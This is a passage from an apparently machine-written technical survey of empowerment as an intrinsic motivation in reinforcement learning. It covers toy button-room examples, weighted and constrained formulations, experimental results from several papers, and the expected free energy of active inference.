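| q fixed as a uniform distribution over actions | Entropy-regularised learning |

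Entropy-regularised learning rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for training simulated robots, works this way. In the cell, an entropy bonus rewards the agent for pressing the buttons at random even though they have no effect, whereas the behaviour bonus is zero there. In the hall, every button has its own outcome, so the two bonuses differ only by a constant and lead to the same policy.

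### The behaviour bonus in the hall

Each outcome in the hall identifies its button with certainty, so log q is zero. In a single round no future value enters either. All that remains of the policy formula is

π(button) ∝ exp( (α/β) × reward of the button )

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and information measured in nats, button 1 gets a factor of e², or 7.39, and the other three each get a factor of 1. The agent therefore presses button 1 with probability 7.39/10.39, or 71%. The remaining 29% of the time, it presses a button that it knows will give a worse outcome. It does so because if it always pressed button 1, its actions would carry no information, and it would have no measurable control even though it could have chosen otherwise.

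This is the same formula that turns utilities into a preference distribution, with β/α in the role of the temperature. The agent therefore brings about the four outcomes in proportion to their preference probabilities. No positive weight makes it press button 1 every time, although a small weight comes close:

| β, per nat (α = 1) | Chance of button 1 | Control exerted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.17 bits |
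| 0.5 | 71% | 1.32 bits |
| 1 | 48% | 1.83 bits |
| 2 | 35% | 1.96 bits |

At a weight of 0.5, the hall is worth 0.5 × ln(10.39), or 1.17, to the agent, and the cell is worth 1. So the agent values the hall, where it will get its preferred outcome 71% of the time, above the cell, where it is certain to get it. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Occasional presses of the other buttons are useful while the agent is still learning what the buttons do, but after that they only keep it from getting its preferred outcome every time.

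### The state bonus in the hall

With the state bonus, the agent's choice of button is no longer random. The agent receives the hall's 2-bit bonus whichever button it presses, so it presses button 1 every time to get the preferred outcome as well. The weight instead affects which room it enters.

Suppose the hall costs 0.4 more to enter than the cell, and let *w* be the weight per bit, with α = 1. Both rooms give a reward of 1, but the hall adds 2w. The agent chooses the hall if

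1 + 2w − 0.4 > 1

which is true when *w* is above 0.2. Above that weight, it pays 0.4 for the ability to bring about three outcomes it doesn't want and won't choose. That could be sensible if its preference might change, or if the designer's estimate of the utilities might be wrong. Neither possibility appears in the sum, and the agent pays the same price in a world where the preference is certain to stay as it is.

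The more serious problem appears when the agent may wait. Suppose the hall has no entry cost, pressing any button ends the episode, and the discount is 0.9. The bonus is a fixed 2 bits for each step the agent spends there. Pressing button 1 at once gives 1 + 2w. Waiting for ever gives

2w + 0.9 × 2w + 0.9² × 2w + … = 2w / (1 − 0.9) = 20w

Waiting for ever is better if 20w > 1 + 2w, so if *w* exceeds 1/18. A short wait does not offer a compromise. Delaying the press by one step adds 2w now and costs a tenth of 1 + 2w, for a net gain of 1.8w − 0.1, and this is positive above the same weight of 1/18. The agent faces the identical choice at the next step, so if it waits once, it never presses. (Counting the wait as a fifth option would raise the hall's empowerment to 2.32 bits and lower the threshold to about 1/21.)

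So an agent with a weight of 0.06 per bit will stay in the hall indefinitely, one button press away from the outcome it prefers. The hall's bonus is only 0.12 a step against a reward of 1, but the agent receives the bonus at every step and the reward only once. The threshold weight is lower for more patient agents, falling to 1/198 at a discount factor of 0.99.

The behaviour bonus can also delay the agent, but the agent is certain to press a button eventually because every action keeps some probability. With β = 0.5 per nat, a discount of 0.9 and waiting as a fifth action, the agent waits with probability 0.70 at each step. On average it waits a little over two steps before it presses a button, and 71% of its presses are on button 1. This weight is about 0.35 per bit, six times the threshold at which an agent with the state bonus never presses.

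A designer can require a minimum level of task performance and let the agent maximise empowerment within that constraint, instead of weighting empowerment against reward. This changes when the agent stops. Some other kinds of bonus provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a bonus that the agent collects again for every step it spends in a state can change it.

### The experiments of 2019

Leibfried and colleagues first computed values for a 16 × 16 grid with walls and a reward of 2 for reaching a goal in the lower left. With pure empowerment, values were highest in the open area at the upper right, far from the goal, and lowest near corners and dead ends. With pure reward, they were highest near the goal. Intermediate weights blended the two maps.

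A second grid had random disturbances and a penalty of 1 for every step, and the episode ended at the goal. Pure empowerment gave the goal a low value, because an agent can't influence anything once the episode is over. A drive for control counts against succeeding whenever success ends the episode, which is the same conflict as in the hall with waiting.

They then built two learning algorithms for MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which software learns to balance poles and move simulated bodies. Neither algorithm started with a model of the physics, so each learned a transition model and an inverse model from experience. The first, empowered actor-critic, used the behaviour bonus. The second, actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment, added the state bonus to the rewards of soft actor-critic. They compared both with three standard algorithms, soft actor-critic, DDPG and PPO, over ten runs each.

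Both new algorithms learned faster at first on the three pendulum tasks, but results on harder tasks were mixed. The behaviour bonus clearly improved early learning for a four-legged "ant", and the state bonus helped soft actor-critic with a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. By the end of training, the empowered actor-critic outperformed DDPG and PPO on every task except the hopper, but it did not consistently beat soft actor-critic. Adding the state bonus to soft actor-critic didn't always help.

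Leibfried and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a reward function may give high rewards in states with little empowerment and low rewards in states with a lot, so that the two signals partly conflict. The choice of baseline may be another reason. Soft actor-critic already rewards varied actions, so the comparison with it tests only the benefit of requiring those actions to have identifiable effects. The clear wins over DDPG and PPO don't show whether the benefit comes from empowerment specifically or would come from any bonus for varied actions.

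Their weights also show how hard it is to guess a safe trade-off. They used a discount of 0.99 and, after preliminary tests on two of the tasks, multiplied rewards by 10 and set β to 0.1. At this ratio, an agent in the hall with the behaviour bonus would press button 1 almost every time. With the state bonus, it would never press, even though the ratio favours reward by 100 to 1, because waiting for ever would be worth 13.9 and pressing at once 10.1. The MuJoCo tasks mostly give reward at every step instead of once at the end, so this kind of stalling is less attractive there.

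Massari and colleagues also used a weighted sum, and the gain in their grid worlds was again faster learning. Both sets of results suggest that empowerment helps most when the agent knows little. Leibfried and colleagues concluded that the most promising next step was a schedule that changes the balance between reward and empowerment during training.

### Lowering the weight during training

Lowering the bonus weight during training can remove both of the problems in the hall. As β falls towards zero, the agent with the behaviour bonus presses button 1 more and more reliably. If the state bonus starts at 0.2 per bit and falls linearly to zero by the middle of training, it drops below 1/18 after 36% of training, and from then on the best policy is to press immediately.

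A constant weight keeps empowerment in the agent's final objective, so the trained agent will always give up some reward for control. A schedule that reduces the weight to zero uses empowerment only to help the agent learn, and leaves the task as its sole final objective. A designer therefore can't use such a schedule to make the trained agent keep its options open.

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent test in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. They estimated empowerment using only recordings of earlier behaviour, by training 50 skills to lead to futures as distinguishable as possible. They then froze the estimate and used it to guide simulated agents that received no task reward until they reached a goal.

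Their maps of empowerment show the conflict that Leibfried and colleagues suspected. When a simulated ant has to push a ball to a target, empowerment rises as the ant approaches the ball and falls sharply when the ant kicks it. When a robot arm has to move a cube, empowerment falls while the arm carries the cube, because the gripper has to stay closed. An agent rewarded for empowerment at every step would have a reason to stay beside the ball without kicking it, and to leave the cube on the table.

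Garg and colleagues warn that empowerment added as an ordinary reward can keep an agent from leaving such states, and they change the bonus to prevent it. They train a network, B(s,a), to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere in an episode that contains action *a* in state *s*, before or after that moment. The agent then maximises

f(s,a,g) + β B(s,a) + a bonus for varied action

where f is a learned score for how well the action leads towards goal *g*. Once the agent has been in a highly empowered state, it keeps the credit for the rest of the episode. In the hall, waiting and pressing would both score 2 bits, so the bonus would cancel out and discounting would favour pressing at once. The bonus would still draw the agent to the hall instead of the cell, even at some extra cost. Garg and colleagues also lower β in a straight line to zero by halfway through training, and report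 that this works better than holding it constant.

Garg and colleagues tested nine combinations of task and recorded data, with five runs each. In five of the combinations, including both versions of the cube task and two of the three versions of the ant maze, the agent learned faster and performed better with the bonus than without it. In the other four, including both versions of the ball task, the bonus made little difference. These results are encouraging, but they somewhat overstate its benefit, because Garg and colleagues tried three values of its weight, β, for each combination and reported the best, while the agent without a bonus had no such setting to choose. The choice mattered on the cube task, where a weight of 10 worked best and a weight of 3 barely helped. On the ant maze, all three weights helped.

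### Empowerment first, reward afterwards

The most extreme schedule is to train on empowerment alone and then switch entirely to the task. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, using grid worlds where the later task was to reach a particular square.

Two ways of pre-training correspond to the behaviour bonus and the state bonus with the reward removed. One trains the agent to act in the way that achieves the channel capacity wherever it is. The other trains it to move to the states with the highest capacity. Both gave a better start than random initial behaviour when the agent then learned with REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning algorithms, but the second worked better. The second method's advantage makes sense for reaching goals in a grid, since a central position is close to most squares.

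The horizon also mattered. If the agent looks 32 steps ahead, it can reach almost every square from almost anywhere, so nearly all states have the same empowerment and the drive has nothing to aim for. Schneider and colleagues therefore add up the empowerment at every horizon and count longer ones less:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

Here Eₙ is *n*-step empowerment, and λ = 0.95 worked without careful tuning. This adds a second discount, separate from the one on reward.

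How much the pre-training helped depended on the learning algorithm used afterwards. The gain was large with REINFORCE and smaller with an actor-critic method that learns from its own value estimates. PPO, a more advanced algorithm, showed no clear improvement. DQN, which learns the value of each action, learned faster and reached a somewhat better final level. Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes learning less erratic, and that PPO and DQN already have other ways of doing this. On this evidence, pre-training partly makes up for a weak learning algorithm. The comparison starts at the switch to the task, so it leaves out the computation needed to calculate empowerment and train on it. That extra computation is worthwhile mainly if the same agent will later learn many tasks.

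Theory also gives a reason not to generalise from grids. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that empowerment guarantees some minimum level of goal-directed ability in worlds with a finite list of states. The guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where a set of skills can have unlimited empowerment and still not help with a later reward, even one that varies smoothly. Empowerment alone also gives no guarantee when later rewards are likely to favour certain states over others, which is the usual situation for a designer who already has some idea of which outcomes the agent should bring about.

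### Separate roles in model-based learning

Some recent systems use empowerment to decide what data to collect for a learned model of the world, and then use the model to plan for the task. They never add empowerment to the task reward.

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, do this in three steps. The agent first learns a model of how its world changes, together with a mask that marks which variables affect which others. It then explores with a policy that is meant to increase its empowerment, and uses what it finds to correct the mask and its model of the reward. Finally, it learns the task with the reward

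r = r_task + λ r_curiosity

Here λ is an ordinary trade-off weight, but it multiplies a curiosity term. That term is high where the masked model predicts the world less accurately than an unmasked one, so it leads the agent to places where the mask may be wrong.

In simulated chemistry, robot-arm and physics tasks, the version of the system that uses statistical independence tests to find causes earned more reward than earlier causal and non-causal methods, and it identified the true causes more accurately. On the hardest chemistry problem, it scored 0.97 for correctly identifying links, compared with 0.94 for an existing method that used the same kind of test. A second version, which finds causes differently, raised the score from 0.85 to 0.93.

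It is less clear that empowerment explains the result. In theory, the exploring policy maximises the difference between the agent's empowerment under the masked model and under the unmasked one, but Cao and colleagues drop part of this expression and maximise only the divergence between the two models' predictions. Seeking out disagreement between models is closer to curiosity than to maximising control.

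*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles more completely. Its agents have an exploring policy that learns only from an intrinsic reward and a task policy that learns only from the task reward, mostly by practising inside a world model the two share. No weight trades one reward against the other, so the task policy can't be rewarded for postponing the task. The designer instead has to decide how long the agent should explore first. The paper compares 24 intrinsic rewards this way, in three families: curiosity about what the model predicts badly, spreading visits over many states, and competency, which includes empowerment and related ways of learning distinguishable skills.

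Curiosity performed best overall. When agents controlled simulated bodies and sensed their own joints directly, many of the intrinsic rewards produced models nearly as useful as those trained on the task itself, and many of the competency methods did better than random exploration. In Craftax Classic, a faster version of the game Crafter, the agents saw only images. The best method reached 51% of the performance of an agent trained on the task, and many competency methods did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect the problem is estimating mutual information from images, which would mean the approximation is at fault rather than empowerment itself.

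The most successful agent in the game explored with a reward for novelty, both within the current episode and over its whole lifetime. After 5 million steps of exploration and 500,000 steps of practice on the task, it scored 15.8. An agent without pre-training scored 5.9 after the same practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. For a single task, learning directly from the reward would therefore have taken fewer steps in total. Separating the two motives removes the risk of endless waiting, but exploration still takes time, and the designer has to decide how much of it the later tasks justify.

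## Maximising empowerment subject to a minimum level of goal performance

A designer cannot tell from a trade-off weight alone how much task performance the agent will give up. In *Empowered Skills* (2017), Gabriel, Akrour and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to return table-tennis balls. The arm earned reward for landing the ball near a target, plus β times the entropy of the landing positions, since an opponent can easily counter a robot that always plays the same shot. This entropy stands in for empowerment, and matches it only where chance plays no part in the result. A standard method without the entropy term scored 18.1. At β = 100 the score was 4% lower, at 17.4, and the landing positions gained 7.5 bits of entropy. At β = 1,000 they gained another 1.8 bits, but some balls hit the net and the score dropped to 10.5. The designer could find out how much each weight would lower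 the score only by trying it.

The alternative is to set a minimum level of performance and maximise the agent's empowerment within that limit. Catenacci Volpi and Polani introduced a measure for this in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* (2020). They define goal-directed empowerment as the channel capacity from actions to later states, computed only over action choices that keep expected task value above a set floor. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) calls this a "reward constraint" and contrasts it with the "tradeoff" of Leibfried and colleagues. The two approaches are mathematically similar, and even more similar in the published experiments.

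### The constrained problem

Suppose that an agent in state *s* considers sequences of *h* actions. The task value of a sequence, Q(s,aʰ), is the reward the agent expects during those *h* steps plus the reward it expects afterwards if it then acts optimally for the task. With a floor F(s), the problem is

maximise I(Aʰ; Sₕ) over p(aʰ|s), subject to Σ p(aʰ|s) Q(s,aʰ) ≥ F(s)

Here Sₕ is the state after *h* steps, which the agent fully observes. The goal-directed empowerment of *s* is the highest mutual information achievable under the condition. Each state has its own performance minimum because a single minimum on the average over all states would not determine the performance required in each one.

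Requiring a minimum level of goal performance does not always reduce empowerment. In the two-button room, where only button 2 is unreliable, the mix of presses that achieves the capacity of 0.32 bits already produces outcome 1 with probability 0.8. If outcome 1 is the goal, any minimum up to 0.8 leaves empowerment unchanged. A minimum of 0.9 requires the agent to press button 1 at least four times in five, which lowers the maximum empowerment to 0.27 bits. If outcome 2 is the goal, a minimum of 0.6 cannot be met, because pressing button 2 every time produces outcome 2 only half the time.

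### The hall under four floors

Since every button in the hall has its own outcome, the mutual information there is simply the entropy of the choice of button, and a floor of *c* means that the agent must press button 1 with probability at least *c*. For any *c* of 0.25 or more, the best mix gives button 1 exactly *c* and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its entropy is

E(c) = c log₂(1/c) + (1 − c) log₂(3/(1 − c))

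At a floor of 0.5 this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.58, or 1.79 bits. At 0.9 it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 4.91, or 0.63 bits.

| Floor on outcome 1 | Chance of each other button | Multiplier µ | Empowerment left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 0 | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 1.10 | 1.79 bits |
| 0.9 | 3.3% | 3.30 | 0.63 bits |
| 1 | 0% | no finite value | 0 bits |

The multiplier µ is the rate at which empowerment, in nats, falls as the minimum level of goal performance rises. µ increases steeply with that minimum. Raising the minimum from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces empowerment by 0.21 bits, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 reduces empowerment by 0.63 bits.

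The floor applies to the average over the agent's options, not to each option. At a floor of 0.9, the hall's 0.63 bits come from occasionally using the three buttons that never produce outcome 1, not from having several good ways of getting it. If every option had to meet the floor by itself, the agent could at best choose among three options, each of which presses button 1 nine times in ten and a different one of the other buttons the remaining time. That choice carries only 0.16 bits.

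The same calculation ranks the rooms. The cell meets every minimum for goal performance but has 0 bits of empowerment, so the hall still ranks above it when the minimum is 0.9. The two tie when the minimum is 1. The noisy room can't meet a minimum above 0.25, and the sign room can't meet one above 0.

### The multiplier and the modified algorithm

To solve the problem, Catenacci Volpi and Polani use the standard method for constrained optimisation. They add the floor to the objective, multiplied by µ, and maximise

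I(Aʰ; Sₕ) + µ ( E[Q(s,Aʰ)] − F(s) )

Either µ is zero, because the most empowered mix meets the floor anyway, or µ is positive and the mix meets the floor exactly. To compute the mix, they first find the optimal task values with an ordinary planning algorithm, and from them Q(s,aʰ) for every action sequence. They then run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with one change. Each round multiplies a sequence's probability by

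exp( D(aʰ) + µQ(s,aʰ) )

where D(aʰ) is the usual divergence, here in nats. Plain empowerment uses D(aʰ) alone. In the hall, a single update gives the final answer, p(button) ∝ exp(µ × utility), so a floor of 0.5 needs exp(µ) = 3 and hence µ = 1.10. That is the formula for the behaviour bonus in a weighted sum, with µ in place of α/β. For one state and one decision, every floor that binds corresponds to some weight, and the designer merely chooses which of the two numbers to fix.

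To enforce a chosen performance floor, the designer solves numerically for the µ that produces it. In their experiments, Catenacci Volpi and Polani instead used the same µ in every state and let it determine each state's floor, because they found no rule for setting floors that would be comparable across states. This is a reasonable way to study the quantity, but, as with a weighted sum, the designer must choose a number without knowing in advance how much it will reduce performance.

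### From a measure to a policy

An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest goal-directed empowerment might not reach its goal. A state's score depends on how many distinguishable futures are good enough by that state's own standard, and doesn't increase if those futures get better. For example, a cell in the middle of a room may offer many acceptable routes to a distant goal, while the cell beside the goal offers one excellent move, so the agent would stay in the middle of the room.

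Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore put the task value back in when they derive the agent's behaviour. Each action gets the score

Σ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + µV(s′) + E(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. E(s′) is goal-directed empowerment there, and V(s′) is the average task value of the action mix that achieves it. The agent takes the action with the highest score, then repeats the comparison from wherever it lands. As with plain empowerment, the agent never acts out the mix itself. In the hall the agent with a behaviour bonus really does press the wrong button some of the time; this one doesn't.

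The formula uses only one step of look-ahead. Its task values are those of an optimal policy, which the agent won't follow. A consistent version would use the values of the agent's own policy, recompute goal-directed empowerment from them, derive a new policy, and repeat until nothing changed. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried this, but the procedure oscillated, probably because the final step picks a single best action. A slight change in the values can then switch the agent from stopping at an obstacle to passing it, which changes the values of all nearby states and may switch it back. The procedure has no convergence guarantee like the one Leibfried and colleagues proved for their equation, which combines both motives in a single set of values and relies on discounting.

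### The cost of a goal in lost bits

All the experiments use grid worlds with known rules, so the agent plans rather than learns. It can move in four directions or stay put. Unless stated otherwise, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches the goal.

On a 9 × 9 grid, Catenacci Volpi and Polani compared two-step goal-directed empowerment with regret, the expected return that the action mix gives up relative to optimal behaviour. At µ = 0, empowerment averaged 1.93 bits over all cells, with a regret of 1.78. Both fell towards zero as µ grew. At µ = 128 the agent followed the optimal policy, and all but four cells had 0 bits; those four had about 0.4. The slips help to explain why so little empowerment remained, because they make exact ties between routes rare. At µ = 128, if one sequence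 is worse than another by a twentieth of a step, its probability relative to the better one shrinks by a factor of about 600 in every update.

The regret of 1.78 extra steps at full empowerment assumes that the agent chooses only two actions for empowerment and then heads optimally for the goal. Two wasted moves could hardly add more than about four steps on any map. An agent that kept maximising empowerment would go to the most open part of the grid and stay there, so its losses would have no limit. The curve is therefore a sound measure of how many options a goal removes over two steps, but a poor guide to how much performance would be lost by an agent that always maximised empowerment.

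Where the agent loses options depends on the layout and the position of the goal. On a grid without slips, an agent that may not waste a single move can be in any of three cells after two moves (1.58 bits) if the goal lies at least two cells up and two cells to the right, but in only one (0 bits) if the goal is straight ahead. The same effect appeared with µ = 1 in a 23 × 23 maze of three rooms, where goal-directed empowerment was lowest along straight lines running through the rooms towards the goal. The drop was larger close to the goal, where the agent has fewer acceptable approaches. The agent also had fewer options in cells against a wall, particularly on the side away from the goal, because the wall blocks some moves and the minimum performance level makes moves further from the goal unlikely.

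### Stopping short

On a 12 × 12 grid with the goal at the edge, the shortest route ran through a narrow tunnel. Catenacci Volpi and Polani computed empowerment over four steps and raised the multiplier:

| µ | Average task value | What the agent does at the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −14.61 | Stops at the entrance |
| 0.04 | −14.49 | Stops one cell inside |
| 0.17 | −13.88 | Goes through and reaches the goal |

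At the two lower settings, the agent also stopped short of the goal itself when it approached from open ground, because an agent has few options in cells at the edge of the grid.

This follows from the scoring formula, in which moving one step closer to the goal raises V by about 1 and so adds about µ to the score. At µ = 0.03, an action that lowers goal-directed empowerment by more than about 0.03 is not worth taking, even if it is the only way forward. The detour around the tunnel didn't help either, because it first led away from the goal.

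This result complicates the idea of a performance floor. An agent that stands still receives −1 per step forever, yet the average task value at that setting is −14.61, only 0.73 lower than at the setting where the agent always reaches the goal. This is because the task value of every plan assumes optimal behaviour after the first four steps, so the agent always has an acceptable plan but never carries out the later steps that would produce the return.

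The same thing can happen on a small scale in the hall if the agent may wait and the discount is 0.9. Waiting once and then pressing button 1 is worth 0.9, which meets a floor of 0.8. After the agent waits, the same plan is still worth 0.9 from the new step, so a floor that restarts at every step never rules out waiting. A floor on the whole episode, counted from its first step, lets the agent wait at most twice, because two waits reduce the return to 0.81 and a third reduces it to 0.73. A constraint can therefore prevent the permanent waiting that a weighted sum allows, but only if it applies to the return the agent actually collects.

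Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the agent's stopping as caution. They say it behaves as if another goal might replace the current one, and that a larger µ resembles a stronger belief that the current goal is final. The comparison is useful for intuition, but the calculation includes no probability of a new goal, so the agent would stop at the tunnel even if its goal could never change.

### Two goals, a penalty and slippery ground

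Another experiment gave the agent two goals on a 13 × 13 grid. On most of the map, moves succeeded 99% of the time. The route to the first goal crossed a cell with a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1, while the route to the second crossed cells where the agent had a 20% chance of slipping.

At µ = 10.2 the agent took the slippery route, as an agent maximising expected return would. At µ = 6.7 it accepted the penalty to avoid the slippery cells. This is the clearest demonstration that the agent is driven to seek control and not merely variety, which the slippery cells would have supplied. Useful values of the multiplier µ also vary widely between maps, so a designer can't reuse a value from one map on another. On this map an agent at µ = 6.7 still gave up reward for control, whereas on the tunnel map µ = 0.17 was enough for the agent to reach its goal from every cell.

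At both settings the agent first travelled up the middle of the grid and turned towards one goal only when it had to, which Catenacci Volpi and Polani call delayed commitment. In the middle, moves towards either goal have good task values and lead to different places, so both kinds stay in the mix and empowerment is high. Once the agent has turned, moves towards the other goal have worse task values and leave the mix. µ limits how long the agent can delay. An agent that ignored empowerment might take the same path wherever a central route is as short as any other, so the experiment shows how the measure breaks such ties more clearly than it shows how much task performance the agent would give up to postpone a choice.

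### The changing-goal test

Low multipliers can make an agent take detours or stop. Catenacci Volpi and Polani justify this loss by arguing that the goal may change, and they tested the idea on an 18 × 18 grid. The shortest route to the first goal again led through a tunnel. With µ = 0.03 and empowerment computed over three steps, the empowered agent took a longer, more open route around it. After 5, 6, 7 or 8 steps, the researchers moved the goal to a random cell, and the empowered and optimal agents each computed a new policy using its own method. They ran 10,000 simulations and averaged the return from the change until the agent reached the new goal. The empowered agent did no worse than the optimal one, and the researchers say it "might be slightly better".

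That is very weak support, because with so many simulations a benefit large enough to matter should have been clear. The test also used only one map, starting point, first goal and multiplier. The same value of µ had left the agent standing outside the tunnel on the smaller grid.

The design favours the empowered agent too. Counting only the return after the change does no harm in itself, because both agents pay 1 per step until then. But the goal moved in every trial, so the comparison never includes the cost of the longer route when the goal stays where it is. If the detour costs *d* extra steps in that case and saves *g* steps when the goal moves, it pays only if

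p × g > (1 − p) × d

where *p* is the chance of a move. With *g* close to zero, the goal would have to move almost every time. Placing the new goal uniformly at random helps as well, since a central position is then a good place to wait. The theoretical guarantee in *The Geometry of Empowerment* likewise requires that later rewards favour no direction in advance.

The test also did not include a simpler competitor, such as an agent that prefers central cells. Catenacci Volpi and Polani accept that measures of centrality could produce similar effects, but argue that empowerment is better where noise matters because it counts only the places an agent can reach under its own control. Their map for the two goals had such noise, but the map for the changing goal was used to test the detour around a tunnel, where a preference for central cells might have done as well.

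### Constraints on what the agent actually earns

Better evidence for robustness comes from a related method published in the same year, which applies its floor to measured performance. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained agents to solve one task in several distinct ways. With *z* standing for a skill, the objective is

maximise I(τ; z), subject to return(z) ≥ best return − ε for every z

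where τ is the path the agent follows. The quantity resembles the effective empowerment of a set of skills. The floor applies to every skill separately, so a useless skill can't hide behind good ones, and a skill that stood still for ever would fail it.

In practice, Kumar and colleagues first trained an ordinary agent and used its highest return as the standard. They then trained five skills on the task reward. A skill also earned a bonus for being distinguishable from the others, but only while its return was within ε of that standard. At test time they put an obstacle in the agent's way, pushed on a joint or switched off some motors. The agent tried each skill once and kept the best.

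Across three simulated bodies, the five skills performed as well as or better than ordinary training under these changes, whether that training produced one policy or five. The advantage over five ordinary policies matters most, because it separates the benefit of having different solutions from the benefit of having five attempts. Different skills also did best under different conditions. For a simulated cheetah running to a target, the skill that did best in the original world was second worst of the five under a moderate push. Adding the two rewards together gave some robustness but less consistently, although it did better for a two-legged walker with failing motors. Each result averages only three training runs, and every method failed when the disturbances were large enough.

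Kumar and colleagues prove this kind of robustness for changed worlds whose best policy follows the same path in the original world and performs within ε of the best policy there. A longer route around a future obstacle qualifies if it lowers performance in the original world by less than ε. The floor therefore has a practical meaning that µ lacks, since it sets how much performance the agent may give up in advance to have an alternative.

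Other methods replace empowerment with a different intrinsic drive and use the constraint to control exploration. *CIM* (2022) rewards an agent for spreading its visits over many states and raises the minimum task performance as the agent improves. Before the agent has found any task reward, both the minimum and its score are zero, so it can concentrate on exploring. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) sets the minimum at the highest possible task return. That figure is unknown during training, so the method trains a second policy on task reward alone and increases the multiplier whenever the exploring policy earns less task reward than the second policy.

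Chen and colleagues tested this on 61 Atari games with a bonus for novelty. An agent trained on a plain weighted sum had a 0.49 probability of outscoring one trained on task reward alone. The constraint raised this probability to 0.65. The constrained agent also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring one whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games the multiplier rose during training, moving the agent from exploration to the task, but in some it fell, which a steadily shrinking bonus could not have reproduced. With a different curiosity bonus, the gains were less consistent.

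These results support adjusting the balance automatically while an agent learns, but not keeping options open afterwards, because if the minimum is set at the optimum, the intrinsic drive can only affect which of the equally good policies the agent follows. In the hall, an agent with such a minimum would have to choose button 1 every time.

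## Expected free energy: preferred outcomes and information gain in one quantity

Active inference combines preferred outcomes and information gain in one quantity, expected free energy, which expands into a term for each. With a weighted sum or a performance floor, the designer starts with two separate motives and has to choose a weight or a threshold to combine them. Expected free energy has no separate trade-off weight, although the strength of the agent's preferences has much the same effect.

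### Beliefs and variational free energy

An active inference agent has a generative model, a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world change, how actions affect them and which observations each state produces. When an observation *o* arrives, the agent has to work out which state *s* probably caused it. The exact calculation is often too slow, so the agent adjusts an approximate belief, Q(s), to minimise the variational free energy

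F = D(Q(s) ‖ P(s)) − E[ln P(o|s)]

P(s) is the agent's belief before the observation, and the average in the second term is over Q(s). The divergence, called complexity, measures how far the agent's belief has moved from P(s). The average, called accuracy, is high when the states the agent now considers probable make the observation likely.

The line that flips one bit in ten shows how these terms balance. Suppose a receiver thinks a 0 and a 1 are equally likely to have been sent, then reads a 1. If it keeps its belief at 50:50, the complexity is zero but F is 1.20 nats, because that belief explains the observation badly. If it becomes certain that a 1 was sent, F is 0.80. The minimum, 0.69, is at 90:10 in favor of a 1, the belief Bayes' rule gives. At its minimum, F equals −ln P(o), which measures how surprising the observation was under the model.

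### Scoring a plan

F can't score a plan, because the plan's observations haven't happened yet. Active inference instead gives each plan π an expected free energy, G(π), and makes plans with a lower G more probable, in proportion to exp(−G). The definition is

G(π) = E[ ln Q(s|π) − ln T(o,s) ]

The average is over the states and observations the agent predicts under the plan. T(o,s) describes the states and observations the agent wants. A designer who has specified only a preference distribution over observations, T(o), needs to complete it. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, do so with the agent's own beliefs about which states go with which observations, so that T(o,s) = T(o) Q(s|o,π). Substituting this gives

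G(π) = −E[ln T(o)] − E[ ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π) ]

The second average is the information gain. Hence

G(π) = −(expected log preference) − (information gain)

An agent that minimises G therefore seeks both preferred outcomes and information, and it always gives one nat of information the same weight as one unit of log preference.

The other standard form comes from Bayes' rule, which says that Q(s|π)/Q(s|o,π) = Q(o|π)/P(o|s). Putting the right-hand side in place of the left gives

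G(π) = D(Q(o|π) ‖ T(o)) + E[H(P(o|s))]

The divergence, called risk, measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts differ from those it prefers. The second term, called ambiguity, measures how uncertain the agent would be, on average, about its observations even if it knew the state.

Both forms give the same total for the four rooms. The table uses the preference distribution at temperature 1, with probability 0.475 on outcome 1 and 0.175 on each of the others. It assumes the agent likes either reading of the sign as much as seeing no sign, and leaves out the constant this adds to every room. All figures are in nats.

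| Plan | Minus expected log preference | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Hall, button 1 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Noisy room | 1.49 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| Sign room | 1.74 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

The cell and the hall tie for first. The sign room has the worst outcome but ranks above the noisy room, because learning the fact on the sign adds 0.69 to its score.

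### What remains when a part is missing

*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes several older theories as special cases of expected free energy. Each follows from removing the agent's preferences, some kind of uncertainty, or both.

| Change | What the agent then pursues | Best room |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes equally preferred | Information gain | Sign room |
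| No credit for information | Expected utility, as in decision theory and reinforcement learning | Cell or hall |
| No ambiguity, because observations reveal the state exactly | Low risk, known in engineering as KL control | Noisy room |
| No preferences and no ambiguity | The widest spread of predicted states | Noisy room |

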